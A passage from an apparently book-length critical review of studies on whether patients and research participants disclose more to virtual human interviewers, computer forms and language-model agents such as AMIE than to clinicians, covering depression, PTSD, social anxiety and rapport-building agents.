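A thirteen-to-none split is too lopsided to be chance, but it does not show that students hid their depression from the agent, because the two interviewers asked different questions. The agent's structured interview averaged 21 minutes and mostly covered current symptoms. The psychologist's averaged 38 minutes and also covered education, work and past illness, any of which could remind someone of a difficult time in their life.

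The answers about alcohol show how much follow-up questions can matter. The totals were similar, but the interviewers agreed on only seven students. Three students had blacked out from drinking in the past year, which was enough for a diagnosis of abuse, but the agent did not diagnose them. Yokotani and colleagues suspect that some people don't see a blackout as a problem, so they answer no when the agent asks about problems with alcohol. If so, the agent missed these diagnoses because it didn't ask what had happened, not because the students were hiding anything.

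The advantage in the paper's title comes from the last row. Yokotani and colleagues conclude that students disclosed more "sex-related" symptoms to the agent, and recommend such agents for clinics that treat sexual problems. This conclusion rests on four students with symptoms of eating disorders. One woman told only the agent that her periods had stopped. A man gave his weight as under 51 kilograms to the agent and over 52 to the psychologist. A second woman told the agent that she binged more than twice a week and the psychologist that she did so once in six months. Another mentioned bingeing only to the agent.

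Most of this has little to do with sex. All four differences favoured the agent, but that could be chance, since four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. The interviewer's sex could also explain the differences, since a woman who mentions her periods to a female character might mention them just as readily to a female psychologist. Even so, these four cases are better evidence of withholding than the counts of diagnoses, because the same person gave two different answers about the same fact.

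Philip, Micoulaud-Franchi and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual human as a new diagnostic tool, a proof of concept study*, came closer to giving the same interview twice. They analysed data from 179 patients at a sleep clinic in Bordeaux who had complaints such as insomnia. Each patient saw a psychiatrist and a virtual agent a few minutes apart, in random order. Both checked the same official criteria for major depression. The agent asked a sequence of questions based on them and used a decision tree to reach a diagnosis, while the psychiatrist held a clinical interview and made a judgement.

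| | Psychiatrist: depressed | Psychiatrist: not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: depressed | 17 | 10 |
| Agent: not depressed | 18 | 134 |

The agent identified 49% of the patients whom the psychiatrist considered depressed, and judged 93% of the others not to be depressed. Its diagnosis matched the psychiatrist's for 84% of patients, but a program that never diagnosed depression would have matched for 80%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, works out at about 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Philip and colleagues call the agent's validity "satisfactory", which is too generous because the agent missed about half the cases.

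The agent missed mild depression most often. It identified 21% of the depressed patients whose symptoms were mild according to a separate questionnaire, 57% of those with moderate symptoms and 73% of those with severe ones. The last figure is doubtful, because the paper reports nine depressed patients with severe symptoms and no whole number out of nine gives 73%. But the pattern makes sense, since a small change in wording can move a patient near the threshold to the other side of it.

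These results don't show whether patients confided less in the agent. Philip and colleagues report that the agent encoded every answer correctly, so faulty speech recognition probably doesn't explain the missed cases. Patients may have played down their symptoms to the agent, or the psychiatrist may have noticed a flat voice and asked again.

The design also hides any advantage the agent might have had, because Philip and colleagues treat the psychiatrist's judgement as the truth. They count the ten patients who met the criteria only with the agent as its errors, so someone who admitted their despair only to the agent would appear in the table as a false positive. Yokotani and colleagues also label their four students with eating disorders "false positives", and only a close reading of the interviews suggested that the agent had elicited information the psychologist had not.

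Patients in the sleep clinic gave the agent an average of 25.4 for acceptability, on a scale from 6 to 30, but did not rate the psychiatrist. In *Trust and acceptance of a virtual psychiatric interview*, Philip, Dupuy and colleagues (2020) later found that 318 outpatients considered such an agent trustworthy, and that older and less educated patients accepted it more readily. High ratings like these show that patients don't mind the agent, but not that they like it as much as a clinician.

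### Social anxiety

People who worry most about being judged might gain most from a virtual interviewer. In *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, Kang and Gratch (2010) tested this with 108 adults from Los Angeles, who imagined they were talking to a possible flatmate. Everyone answered the same ten questions, including what they felt most guilty about and what their most common sexual fantasy was. A third saw an interviewer on ordinary video, a third saw video filtered to show only outlines, and a third saw the nodding Rapport Agent.

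Two coders rated how intimate each disclosure was. Among people who met the virtual human, those with more social anxiety disclosed more. Each additional standard deviation of anxiety was associated with 0.48 standard deviations more disclosure, after controlling for self-consciousness. More anxious people also spoke more words to the virtual human. Neither relationship was significant in the two video groups.

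Kang and Gratch conclude that anxious people reveal more to a virtual human than to a real one on video. Their analysis does not establish this, because they examined each group separately and did not test whether the relationship between anxiety and disclosure differed between them. The virtual-human group had only 36 people, so the 95% interval for its figure of 0.48 is wide, from about 0.15 to 0.81. The video group's figure would have to be about zero or negative to differ reliably from that.

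The slope also doesn't show whether it was the anxious or the relaxed people who behaved differently. If relaxed people disclosed less to the virtual human while anxious people disclosed as much as usual, the anxious people would still be the more open ones in that group. To show that the virtual human helped anxious people, Kang and Gratch would have had to compare how much equally anxious people disclosed in each condition.

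Kang and Gratch told everyone in the virtual-human group that another participant controlled the character, so these people thought a human was listening, and the finding doesn't show how people respond to a machine. They also thought that their partner saw them as a similar character, whereas people in the ordinary video group showed their own faces. Anxious people may simply have liked not being seen. That would be useful for online therapy with a human therapist, but it gives little reason to replace the therapist with a program.

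### Different measures, different winners

Pickard and Roster (2020), in *Using computer automated systems*, measured disclosure of sensitive information through participants' own reports and trained judges' scores. They found no significant difference between an animated agent and a human interviewer, although people disclosed more to a recorded voice with no face. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that the average difference in disclosure to human and artificial partners was near zero. It is also compatible with the results from Japan, where the psychologist had an advantage on mood and anxiety and the agent had a possible advantage on eating disorders. A study that combined those topics could easily find little or no overall difference.

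Results for nonverbal behaviour conflict too. According to *Differentiating depression using facial expressions in a virtual avatar communication system*, replacing a human interviewer with a virtual avatar had no effect on people's emotions, facial expressions or direction of gaze, whether or not they had symptoms of depression. Yokotani and colleagues found that students' right eyes moved more with the psychologist than with the virtual agent. They interpret eye movement as a sign of negative emotion. But the difference was not significant for the left eye, and the two interviews used different recording equipment, so I would not rely much on this result.

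University of Reading's *Digital mental health tools need human touch* (2025) describes an experiment in which 75 people took part in online psychological interviews. Emotional engagement and perceived empathy were higher when a human was involved, even in a scripted role. Because a script limits how far a human can improve on a program's questions, better questioning is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

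*Don't send an avatar to do a human's job* (2021) reports that 296 adults, asked about 41 topics that varied in how embarrassing they were, said they would rather talk to a human whatever the topic. The University of Otago's account of the research (2021) adds that this preference was very slight for depression and anxiety. Yet those were the subjects on which the Japanese students told the psychologist most and the agent least, so people's stated preferences are a poor guide to what they will tell an interviewer.

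### AMIE and physicians

Google has compared its medical language model AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) with physicians in a series of trials. AMIE has no face, so it is not a virtual human, but it can follow up on an answer in a way the older agents could not.

In the first trial, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), actors playing patients held typed conversations with AMIE and with primary care physicians. The actors rated AMIE significantly higher on 24 of 26 aspects of the consultation. Physicians do not usually see patients by text, and a doctor who types briefly to save time can seem curt.

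*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a version of AMIE that took the history but left medical advice to a supervising physician. Patient actors strongly preferred it to the human clinicians, including for putting them at ease, listening and showing empathy. One group of clinicians was made up of physicians and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who tended to outscore the physicians on many independent ratings. The size of the gap between an agent and a human therefore depends on which humans the researchers recruit.

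In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the physicians could speak to the patients. Fifteen actors played the patients in 100 medical scenarios with AMIE by video, AMIE by text and a physician by video. On video, AMIE and the physicians could see and hear the actors, but the actors could not see them, because AMIE had no animated character and the physicians kept their cameras off. Video consultations lasted about nine minutes with both AMIE and the physicians.

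The actors rated AMIE higher for assessing and explaining their condition. Ratings for empathy and for addressing their concerns did not differ significantly. Physicians scored higher for building rapport and partnership, but this difference was not significant either, although the abstract reports it as a preference for physicians. In interviews, actors said that AMIE did not rush them and always asked whether they had anything to add, while the physicians had a more natural rhythm and made a better personal connection.

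AMIE had a clear lead over physicians on empathy in the 2025 trial, but patient actors no longer rated it higher in 2026, even though the newer version ran on more recent models. The trials differ in several ways, but a likely reason is that physicians come across better when they can talk. They might have done even better with their cameras on.

The result also depends on who does the rating. Independent physicians who reviewed the same video consultations gave AMIE 82% of the maximum empathy score and the human physicians 71%. These reviewers may reward the correct expression of sympathy, whereas the person on the call also notices awkward pauses. Only fifteen actors took part in the 300 consultations, and the analysis matched ratings by scenario rather than by actor, so one actor's like or dislike of AMIE could affect many ratings.

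Actors can judge how an interviewer treats them, but they cannot show whether patients would be more open with an AI, because their symptoms come from a script and they lose nothing by admitting to them. The difference between AMIE's score of 86% for history-taking and the physicians' 78% therefore reflected how well each asked questions.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Up to five days before an urgent care appointment, 100 adults typed to AMIE, and their clinician could then read the transcript. Patients mostly rated AMIE well for politeness, listening and putting them at ease, and most would happily use it again. In interviews, some described it as empathetic and said it lacked the intimidation or pressure they often felt in clinical settings.

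Fewer than half the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. They also rated the conversation lower than actors had in earlier AMIE studies. It is not surprising that real patients worried more about confidentiality, since actors don't give the company their own medical information to store.

Two of the 114 people who began a conversation with AMIE wanted help with something other than the complaint on their record. One concern was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, both of which the study excluded. These two patients had evidently told AMIE something that the clinic's records did not show, but they might have told a doctor too. Every patient talked to AMIE and nobody rated a comparable interview with a clinician, so the study cannot show whether patients would have told a clinician more or less.

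These patients also lacked the privacy that is supposed to make a virtual interviewer easier to talk to, because a physician watched every conversation through a shared screen and they knew it. If they felt less pressure than in a consultation, a more likely reason is that they could type at their own pace and the interviewer used plain language and did not hurry them.

### Why a difference has no single cause

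Replacing a clinician with an agent changes several things at once, but each study kept some of them constant.

| Study | Kept the same | Still different |
|---|---|---|
| Yokotani and colleagues | The students, who met both interviewers | Questions, length, interviewer's sex and expertise, human or machine |
| Philip and colleagues, sleep clinic | The patients and the diagnostic criteria | Follow-up, appearance, human or machine |
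| Kang and Gratch | The ten questions and the belief that a person was in control | Interviewer's appearance, and whether participants' own faces were visible |
| Nagda and colleagues, video | The scenarios, the video link and the lack of a visible interviewer | Voice, questions, medical skill, human or machine |

These influences can also offset each other. Suppose the privacy of talking to an agent leads each patient to mention three more symptoms, but the agent's poor follow-up questions lead them to mention five fewer. The researcher sees two fewer symptoms and concludes that patients held back from the agent, even though they were more willing to talk to it.

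Having everyone meet both interviewers, as in Japan and Bordeaux, does not separate the causes. People who have just described their symptoms may also shorten the story the second time, or remember more of it. Randomizing the order spreads this effect evenly between the interviewers but does not remove it.

Researchers can reduce the differences between the two interviews by using the same medium for both. *Can AI interview?* (2026) randomly assigned people to a chat interview led by either an AI or a human, so participants neither saw nor heard the interviewer. They learned on arrival which interviewer they would have, so the study could not separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of interviewing skill. The researchers also discarded all four AI interviews from the first day, when the system repeated questions and once wrote long irrelevant passages, but kept that day's four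 human interviews. That is reasonable for judging a working system, though a clinic would have to deal with the failures. With 41 interviews left, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, of around 0.9 standard deviations.

Language models have changed which of these causes matters most. Much of the Japanese agent's shortfall on depression and anxiety probably arose because it asked less and followed up poorly, whereas AMIE now outscores physicians at taking a history. The old result may therefore not hold for a current agent. The AMIE trials don't settle this, because the clinic study excluded patients who came about their mental health and the video trial used actors. In a direct test, a psychologist and a language-model agent would ask patients with depression the same questions, with equal freedom to follow up, and researchers would check both sets of answers against relatives'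 accounts or medical records.

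## Whether a human face helps or hinders disclosure to a computer

Researchers were using computers to ask patients awkward questions long before the computers could display a human face. In the early 1970s, John Greist and David Gustafson of the University of Wisconsin programmed a computer to interview depressed patients and predict who might attempt suicide. According to *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017), results that Greist's group published in 1973 showed that people felt more positive about the computer than about traditional methods and gave more honest answers about suicidal thoughts.

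If a computer without a face already makes people more open, adding an animated interviewer could undo some of the benefit. Its nods and sympathy may build rapport, but its face may make patients feel watched. An animated interviewer therefore has to do better than both a clinician and an ordinary form on a screen.

### Computers, paper and interviewers

*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 in which people answered personal questions either on a computer or in a more traditional way. People disclosed more on the computer, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.33). Without six outlying studies, the average effect was 0.21.

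The computer's advantage was 0.62 compared with a face-to-face interviewer but only 0.20 compared with paper. This suggests that removing the interviewer mattered more than introducing the computer, although the comparison is rough because the two averages come mostly from different studies. The advantage was also larger for sensitive questions, such as those about mental health or crime (0.35), than for other questions (0.16), and larger for medical and psychiatric patients than for students or other adults.

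The effect was 0.63 in studies published up to 1982, 0.44 in those from 1987 to 1991, and even smaller in the most recent studies. Weisband and Kiesler had expected a decline as people learned what computers could do with their answers, but students, who probably knew computers best, did not show a smaller effect than other adults. Changes in the forms may also explain the decline. Early programs often did not let people change an answer, so some people may have revealed things they would have crossed out on paper.

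Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, compared computers only with paper, using surveys of about 125,000 people from 1991 to 2010. Reports of sensitive behaviour were about 1.19 times as common on a computer, so if 10% of people admit to something on paper, about 12% would admit to it on a computer. The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour, 1.17 for substance use, and 1.07 for being a victim of something such as abuse. The last ratio is not reliably different from no effect.

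The overall average combines results that differed with privacy. In the American samples, the estimated ratio was 1.61 when people answered alone and 1.18 when others were taking the survey nearby. Estimates for the same samples fell from 1.25 for 1995 to 1.08 for 2000, then rose to 1.19 for 2005, so the advantage did not simply fade as computers became ordinary.

Two other meta-analyses found no advantage for computers. Dodou and de Winter (2014) state their conclusion in their title, *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys*. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* found an overall difference of 0.01 between computer and paper across scales of social desirability, personality and mental illness.

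These findings are compatible with those of Gnambs and Kaspar, who counted admissions of particular acts, such as using cocaine. A psychological scale adds up answers to many milder statements, and someone who admits to drug use only on a computer may still describe their character the same way on paper and on screen. The scales of mental illness are more relevant to a clinic. Moving a symptom questionnaire from paper to a screen probably changes the answers very little, but removing an interviewer may change them a lot.

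### Adding a face

Weisband and Kiesler describe an early experiment by Sproull and colleagues in which a computer "counsellor" questioned people through either a talking face or text. People revealed less to the talking face and rated it less favourably than the text. In an unpublished study by Kiesler, Sieff and Geary, a small picture of the interviewer on the screen did not inhibit people the way a real interviewer's presence did. A still picture may therefore not reduce disclosure, even if a talking face does.

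Sproull's experiment compared a talking face with silent text, so it varied both the face and the voice. *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* reports a better-controlled experiment with 235 people. Some met a human interviewer face to face, and some met one of two animated interviewers, one with more facial movement than the other. The rest heard recorded questions and answered on a computer without seeing anyone (audio computer-assisted self-interviewing). Everyone heard the same interviewer's voice, and the animated faces used movements captured from that interviewer.

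On most of the questions examined, people disclosed more to the voice alone than to the human or either animated interviewer. The researchers found some evidence that people's comfort during the interview explained part of the difference. Because the animated interviewers were also automated, the researchers concluded that the face made people disclose less.

The choice of questions may have exaggerated this result. The researchers examined the animated interviewers only on the ten questions where the voice-only and face-to-face groups had differed, usually because the voice-only group disclosed more. Some of these questions were probably selected partly because the voice-only group happened to include more people with something to report. Since the animated interviewers were compared with that same group, it would tend to show more disclosure even if a face had no effect. Asking the ten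 questions again with new participants would remove this bias.

Pickard and Roster's finding that people disclosed more to a recorded voice also suggests that a face hinders disclosure. However, they compared the voice with the animated agent and the human interviewer combined. Combining the two makes a difference easier to detect, but it doesn't establish that the agent alone inhibited anyone. They divided 158 students among the three conditions, so they could reliably detect a difference between the agent and the human only if it was at least about half a standard deviation.

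People can be guarded even when they cannot see a face. Chang and Krosnick (2010) randomly assigned people to answer questions on a computer or over an intercom with a human interviewer. The intercom group gave more socially desirable answers. This may be because they knew a person was listening, or because speaking aloud is more inhibiting than using a keyboard.

If a clinic uses a face, one that nods will probably get longer answers, as in von der Pütten's experiment. But that experiment had no condition without a face, so it gives no reason to prefer a nodding face to a voice alone.

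### Meeting the same face every week

A patient who reports symptoms from home may meet the same virtual human dozens of times. Vardoulakis (2013) studied systems for this kind of use in the dissertation *Social Desirability Bias and Engagement in Systems Designed for Long-Term Health Tracking*. Gratch and colleagues cite it for the finding that answers drifted towards what is socially desirable with a virtual human but not with text.

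Northeastern University's *How to keep them coming back for more* reports that drinkers were more likely than non-drinkers to keep using the text system, while non-drinkers were more likely to keep using the animated agent. The article suggests that drinkers may have felt judged by the agent.

Such a pattern could also make answers look more respectable over time without anyone changing what they say. Suppose 50 drinkers and 50 non-drinkers start using an agent and all report their drinking honestly. If 20 of the drinkers stop using it, the share of users who report drinking falls from 50% to 37.5%. Researchers therefore have to track the same individuals' answers to find out whether people are becoming less honest. Even if honesty doesn't change, a clinic can't use the agent to monitor drinkers who have stopped using it.

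### Soldiers, careers and embarrassment

Lucas and colleagues studied American service members returning from a deployment, who have a more practical reason to keep quiet about symptoms of PTSD. They fill in an official health form that includes three yes-or-no questions about these symptoms, covering unwanted memories or nightmares, avoidance of reminders, and being constantly on guard. The answers go into their military health records, and service members worry that they could later lose a posting or a security clearance because of a "yes".

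Fear for a career depends on who will eventually see the answer, whereas embarrassment can arise in front of any listener, even one with no power over the speaker. Removing the person's name from the form should reduce the fear, and replacing the listener with a machine is supposed to reduce the embarrassment. A virtual interviewer that sent its transcript to the military would at best remove the embarrassment.

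In the first study, 29 members of the Colorado National Guard, just back from a year in Afghanistan, answered the questions in three ways. They filled in the official form within two days of the other two tests. In a private room, they answered the questions on a computer, under a participant number instead of their name. Then they talked to a virtual interviewer, whose questions followed the same pattern as Ellie's in SimSensei. Two coders marked each spoken answer as "yes" or "no" and agreed on every one. The analysis included only 24 people because of equipment failures.

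The second study had 132 participants, both veterans and people still serving, and 126 of them completed both tests. It did not use the official form. The table shows the average number of symptoms reported, out of three. The last two rows split the second study's participants by their scores on a longer PTSD questionnaire.

| Group | Official form | Anonymous form | Virtual interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
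| First study (24 people) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Second study (126 people) | – | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| Second study, milder symptoms (64 people) | – | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Second study, more severe symptoms (62 people) | – | 1.95 | 1.92 |

The averages in the first study correspond to 6 "yes" answers on the official form, 8 on the anonymous form and 19 to the virtual interviewer, out of a possible 72. People reported significantly more to the interviewer than on the official form (p = 0.01) or the anonymous one (p = 0.04). The two forms did not differ significantly (p = 0.66).

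The study was too small to show that anonymity made no difference, though its results seem to suggest that soldiers cared little about their careers and a great deal about having a sympathetic listener. A 95% interval calculated from the published figures puts the effect of anonymity between about 0.3 fewer symptoms and 0.5 more. The upper end is about as large as the interviewer's 0.46-symptom advantage over the anonymous form. Lucas and colleagues also cite a much larger survey, by Warner and colleagues, in which reports of mental health symptoms were two to four times as common on an anonymous form. However, the people who filled in that form had volunteered, and may have had more symptoms to report.

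The interview was less anonymous than the anonymous form, because the researchers recorded it on video. They promised nobody outside the team would see the recordings, but a recording still shows who is speaking. That should have made people more guarded with the interviewer, so something else must have encouraged them to report more. Lucas and colleagues treat the form and the interview as equally anonymous, and therefore credit rapport for the difference.

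One possible explanation is that the questions were worded differently. The question on the form was whether an experience had been so "frightening, horrible, or upsetting" that in the past month the person had been constantly on guard, watchful or easily startled. The interviewer asked about "any times recently when you felt jumpy or easily startled". Someone who had jumped at a slammed door could truthfully answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

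The second study removed this difference by using the interviewer's wording on the anonymous form. The gap was then 0.16 symptoms, or about one extra symptom for every six people. That is about a third of the gap in the first study, and it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). The participants also differed between the studies, so the wording may not explain the whole reduction.

The interview still differed from the form in other ways. "Can you tell me about any bad dreams?" is natural in conversation but odd to answer by choosing "yes" or "no". A person talking freely can describe something minor and leave the coder to decide whether it counts. The interview also always came after the anonymous form, so people had already had time to think about the questions. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge the open-ended answers and the order as possible explanations, and suggest testing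 the first with an open-ended paper form.

In the second study, the advantage came entirely from people with milder symptoms. Lucas and colleagues suggest that a virtual interviewer could find people whom ordinary questionnaires miss, perhaps because those people fear stigma. The same result would appear if they were not hiding their symptoms but thought them too slight for a "yes" on a form, and mentioned them when an interviewer asked them to talk.

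Comparing veterans with active-duty participants might have helped to separate career worries from embarrassment, since veterans no longer have a military career to protect. Veterans reported an average of 1.27 symptoms and active-duty participants 0.16. Lucas and colleagues describe the active-duty group as less willing to report symptoms, but that group may also have had fewer of them. The interviewer's advantage did not differ significantly between the groups, but the standard errors imply that only about 17 of the 126 participants were on active duty, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

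Lucas's results are compatible with those of the voice-only experiments. People may report more symptoms when they answer an open-ended question aloud than when they fill in a form, and adding a face may slightly reduce that benefit. Lucas and colleagues did not test a voice without a face, so their studies don't show that the virtual human's appearance helped.

### More disclosure and more accurate answers

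Researchers in this field usually assume that people are being more honest when they report more symptoms or misdeeds. This is reasonable for behaviour that most people want to hide. Gnambs and Kaspar cite research in which the share of smokers was up to 9 percentage points lower in surveys than in biological tests, so a method that gets more people to admit smoking is probably more accurate. The assumption is weaker for symptoms, because they are matters of degree and some people exaggerate them, for instance to get sympathy or treatment.

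A method can produce more disclosure but less accuracy. Suppose 20 of 100 soldiers have a symptom. On a form, 10 of them report it and nobody else does, so the form is wrong about 10 people. In an interview, 15 of the 20 report it, but so do 10 soldiers with only ordinary jumpiness. The interview produces 25 reports instead of 10, but it is wrong about 15 people (5 missed and 10 wrongly identified). It might still be the better screening test, since missing a sick soldier can be worse than examining a healthy one.

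Lucas and colleagues did not compare the soldiers' answers with a clinician's diagnosis, and the longer PTSD questionnaire in the second study was another self-report. Pickard and Roster used self-reports and judges' scores, which can't show whether a story was true either.

Some studies of computers without faces used other evidence. Chang and Krosnick found that concurrent validity, or how closely answers agree with other measures that should be related to them, was higher on the computer than over the intercom. This suggests that the computer answers were better as well as less flattering. Part of the improvement may have come from concentration, because people on the computer also took fewer shortcuts in answering.

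Time's *A computer may know* describes research on suicide risk that compared the Wisconsin computer's predictions with those of therapists in 72 cases. It gives a "tentative yes" to the question of whether the computer could do as well, but the computer correctly identified three patients, a very small number on which to base a verdict.

In *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*, Levine, Ancil and Roberts studied 102 patients in hospital after deliberate self-harm. Each patient answered a questionnaire on a computer and then saw a psychiatrist, and the computer predicted suicidality better than the psychiatrist did. This may be because the program scores the same answers the same way for everyone, whereas the patient's personality affected how the psychiatrist perceived the symptoms. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that patients were more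 candid with the computer. A clinician who scored a standard questionnaire might have had much of the same advantage.

Better tests of a face's effect would compare what people say with a record of what they did. A pedometer can check the number of steps a person reports to an animated character or on a form, and a blood or urine test can check reports of smoking or drug use. If people who saw a face gave answers further from the record than people who heard only a voice, the face would be causing misreporting, not just shorter or less intimate answers.

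### Faces for language-model agents

In *Avatar Appearance Beyond Pixels*, Ashrafi, Graf and colleagues (2025) had 47 people answer 30 health questions read aloud in turn by six animated characters: two doctors, two characters in casual clothes, a goth and a beaver. Almost two-thirds of those who chose a favourite picked a doctor, two people picked the beaver and nobody picked the goth. The researchers concluded that seeming competent mattered most to people's choice, and that human-likeness had little effect on people's willingness to share health information.

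The study measured how comfortable people said they felt, not how much they revealed, and an experimenter stayed in the room. Every character had a face, so the study can't show whether people would have been more comfortable without one. The characters read fixed questions and did not respond to the answers, so they were closer to the animated interviewers of 2013 than to a language-model agent.

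Older programs could say so little that a face was one of the few ways to make them seem attentive. A language model can ask a relevant follow-up question or acknowledge distress in plain text, so it may be able to build some rapport without a face. But this ability could also make a text agent feel more like a listener with opinions. If so, removing the face would no longer give patients the privacy of a form. Cox notes that studies conflict on how an agent's social presence affects disclosure, and cites several in which people revealed more when a chatbot first disclosed something about itself.

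Researchers could isolate the effect of a face by running one language model, with the same instructions, as a text chat, a voice and an animated character. They would need to ask about something they can verify and repeat the interview over several weeks, since Vardoulakis's work suggests that the effect of a face may grow with time. Until such studies are done, a clinic that wants frank answers about drinking or drug use has more reason to start with text or a voice than with a face.

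## Rapport and the feeling of being understood

Designers give virtual interviewers faces mainly because nods, glances and shifts of posture help people build rapport. For a program to have the same effect, it has to respond at the right moment, and once the conversation becomes personal, its responses also have to fit what the person said. Early researchers tested timing, using animated listeners that did not speak. Since 2023, much of the research has examined how much empathy people perceive in language models' written replies.

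### How the Rapport Agent listens

The Rapport Agent reacts to people's voices and movements without understanding their words. *Virtual Rapport* (Gratch, Okhmatovskaia and colleagues, 2006) describes how it works. A stereo camera tracks the speaker's head, and software detects nods, headshakes and glances to the side. Because the speaker sits in a fixed chair, head position also shows which way they are leaning. A second program measures the loudness and pitch of the voice, updating the pitch measurement every 20 milliseconds. It looks for cues, such as a drop in pitch, that would normally prompt a human listener to nod or murmur "uh-huh".

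A set of rules turns these signals into movements. The agent nods when the speaker's voice drops in pitch or gets louder, and it copies the speaker's nods, headshakes, glances and changes of posture. An earlier version always gave the same response to the same signal, which made it seem robotic, so the designers made the responses partly random. For example, when the speaker reaches a point that invites a nod, the agent might have a 0.6 probability of nodding and a 0.2 probability of looking up.

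The agent's lack of understanding causes trouble when a gesture it copies has a meaning. In *Can virtual humans be more engaging than real ones?* (Gratch, Wang and colleagues, 2007), a woman retelling a cartoon moved her head slightly from side to side as she said that the cat was dressed as a bellhop. The agent detected a headshake and copied it. She paused, said an emphatic "yes" and seemed to lose her train of thought, apparently because she thought the listener disagreed.

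In the first test, 28 employees of the researchers' institute retold a cartoon to either the Rapport Agent or a character that moved at random and never nodded. The median speaking time was 189 seconds with the Rapport Agent and 99 seconds with the other character. People who spoke to the Rapport Agent also made fewer slips and hesitations per second, but only about 30% of them said they felt a connection.

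The researchers later added 18 people who told the story to a human listener face to face. These people talked for an average of 102 seconds, compared with 190 for those who spoke to the Rapport Agent, so Gratch and colleagues describe the agent as more engaging than a person. However, they had not randomly assigned people to the human listener, and ratings of rapport did not differ. In a later experiment with random assignment and a different story, speakers talked for about as long to a human (115 seconds) as to the agent (131 seconds).

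### Well-timed and badly timed nods

*Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents* (Gratch, Wang and colleagues, 2007) reports that later experiment, which tested whether the timing of nods matters or only their number. Speakers watched two short films about sexual harassment and described them to a listener. Twenty spoke to a human face to face and 24 to the Rapport Agent. Another 24 saw a recording of movements that the agent had made for an earlier speaker, so the nods were about as frequent but unrelated to what the current speaker was doing. The last 20 saw a character that copied a real listener's head movements and posture, but not facial expressions.

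The experimenters told everyone who saw a character that it represented the human listener, so the results may not apply to a known machine.

Speakers rated rapport on ten statements, and the researchers counted their words and pause fillers such as "um". The table shows averages.

| Measure | Human, face to face | Rapport Agent | Badly timed agent | Copy of a real listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
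| Rapport (0–8) | 5.53 | 5.04 | 4.79 | 4.46 |
| Felt a connection (0–8) | 5.60 | 4.65 | 4.56 | 4.20 |
| Listener was trustworthy (0–7) | 4.89 | 3.65 | 4.56 | 4.40 |
| Feedback was distracting (0–8) | 2.45 | 2.62 | 3.64 | 4.15 |
| Pause fillers | 6.75 | 13.08 | 14.00 | 15.40 |

Gratch and colleagues conclude that the Rapport Agent was as good as a human listener at creating rapport. The human scored 0.49 points higher, a difference that was not significant, but the groups were small. A 95% interval calculated from the published standard errors runs from about 0.4 points in the agent's favour to 1.4 in the human's, and 1.4 points is about one standard deviation. Speakers also trusted the Rapport Agent significantly less than the human.

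The character that copied a real listener received the lowest rapport rating, significantly below the human's. Gratch and colleagues suggest that human listeners often responded with facial expressions, which this character did not show. The listeners also watched the speaker on a monitor, so they may have been less engaged and given less feedback. A real person behind a character evidently does little for rapport if that person's reactions don't reach the speaker.

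The evidence that timing matters is weaker than the paper suggests. The complete groups used almost the same number of pause fillers with the well-timed agent as with the badly timed one. The significant difference comes from 12 matched pairs. In each pair, the agent responded to one speaker, and the other later saw a recording of the same movements, which were therefore badly timed. Speakers in these pairs averaged 15.75 pause fillers with the badly timed agent and 8.00 with the well-timed one (p = 0.01).

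Matching is a sensible way to keep the number of nods the same, but the result depends heavily on which half of the well-timed group the researchers analysed. All 24 people who spoke to the well-timed agent averaged 13.08, so the 12 left out must have averaged about 18, more than the badly timed group. Even in the matched pairs, rated rapport did not differ significantly.

People in the matched pairs also said more to the badly timed agent, an average of 459 words compared with 299. The researchers in the cartoon studies had interpreted longer stories as a sign of engagement, but people may talk longer either because they are enjoying themselves or because they aren't sure the listener has understood. The extra words people spoke to a nodding character in von der Pütten's experiment are ambiguous for the same reason.

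### Shy, agreeable and conscientious speakers

Bad timing may matter more to people who already worry about how they come across. Kang, Gratch and colleagues (2008), in *Does the Contingency of Agents' Nonverbal Feedback Affect Users' Social Anxiety?*, tested this with data from the same experiment. With the badly timed agent, shyer speakers felt more embarrassed, thought they had told the story less well and felt less rapport. Each additional standard deviation of shyness went with 0.69 standard deviations more embarrassment, after controlling for self-consciousness. The researchers found no significant relationships of this kind with the other three listeners.

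A badly timed nod could plausibly worry an anxious person. However, Kang and colleagues tested five outcomes in each of four small groups, so about one of their 20 tests would be significant by chance. They also did not test whether the effect of shyness differed between the groups.

Shyer speakers trusted the human listener less than more confident speakers did. The researchers suggest that shy people may therefore trust a virtual human more than a real one, but this does not follow, because shy people could trust a virtual human even less.

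Kang, Watt and Gratch, in *Associations between Interactants' Personality Traits and Their Feelings of Rapport*, found that more agreeable people felt more rapport with the Rapport Agent (a standardised slope of 0.51) but not with a human listener (0.01). More conscientious people felt more rapport with the human (0.63) but not with the agent (0.04).

These results would need to hold up in a larger study before a clinic used them to decide who should see a virtual interviewer. The study had only 44 speakers, so the researchers relaxed their threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.10. The difference between the two listeners had p = 0.06 for each trait. Kang and colleagues had expected both traits to help with both kinds of listener, and had no explanation for what they found.

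### Rapport in the SimSensei interviews

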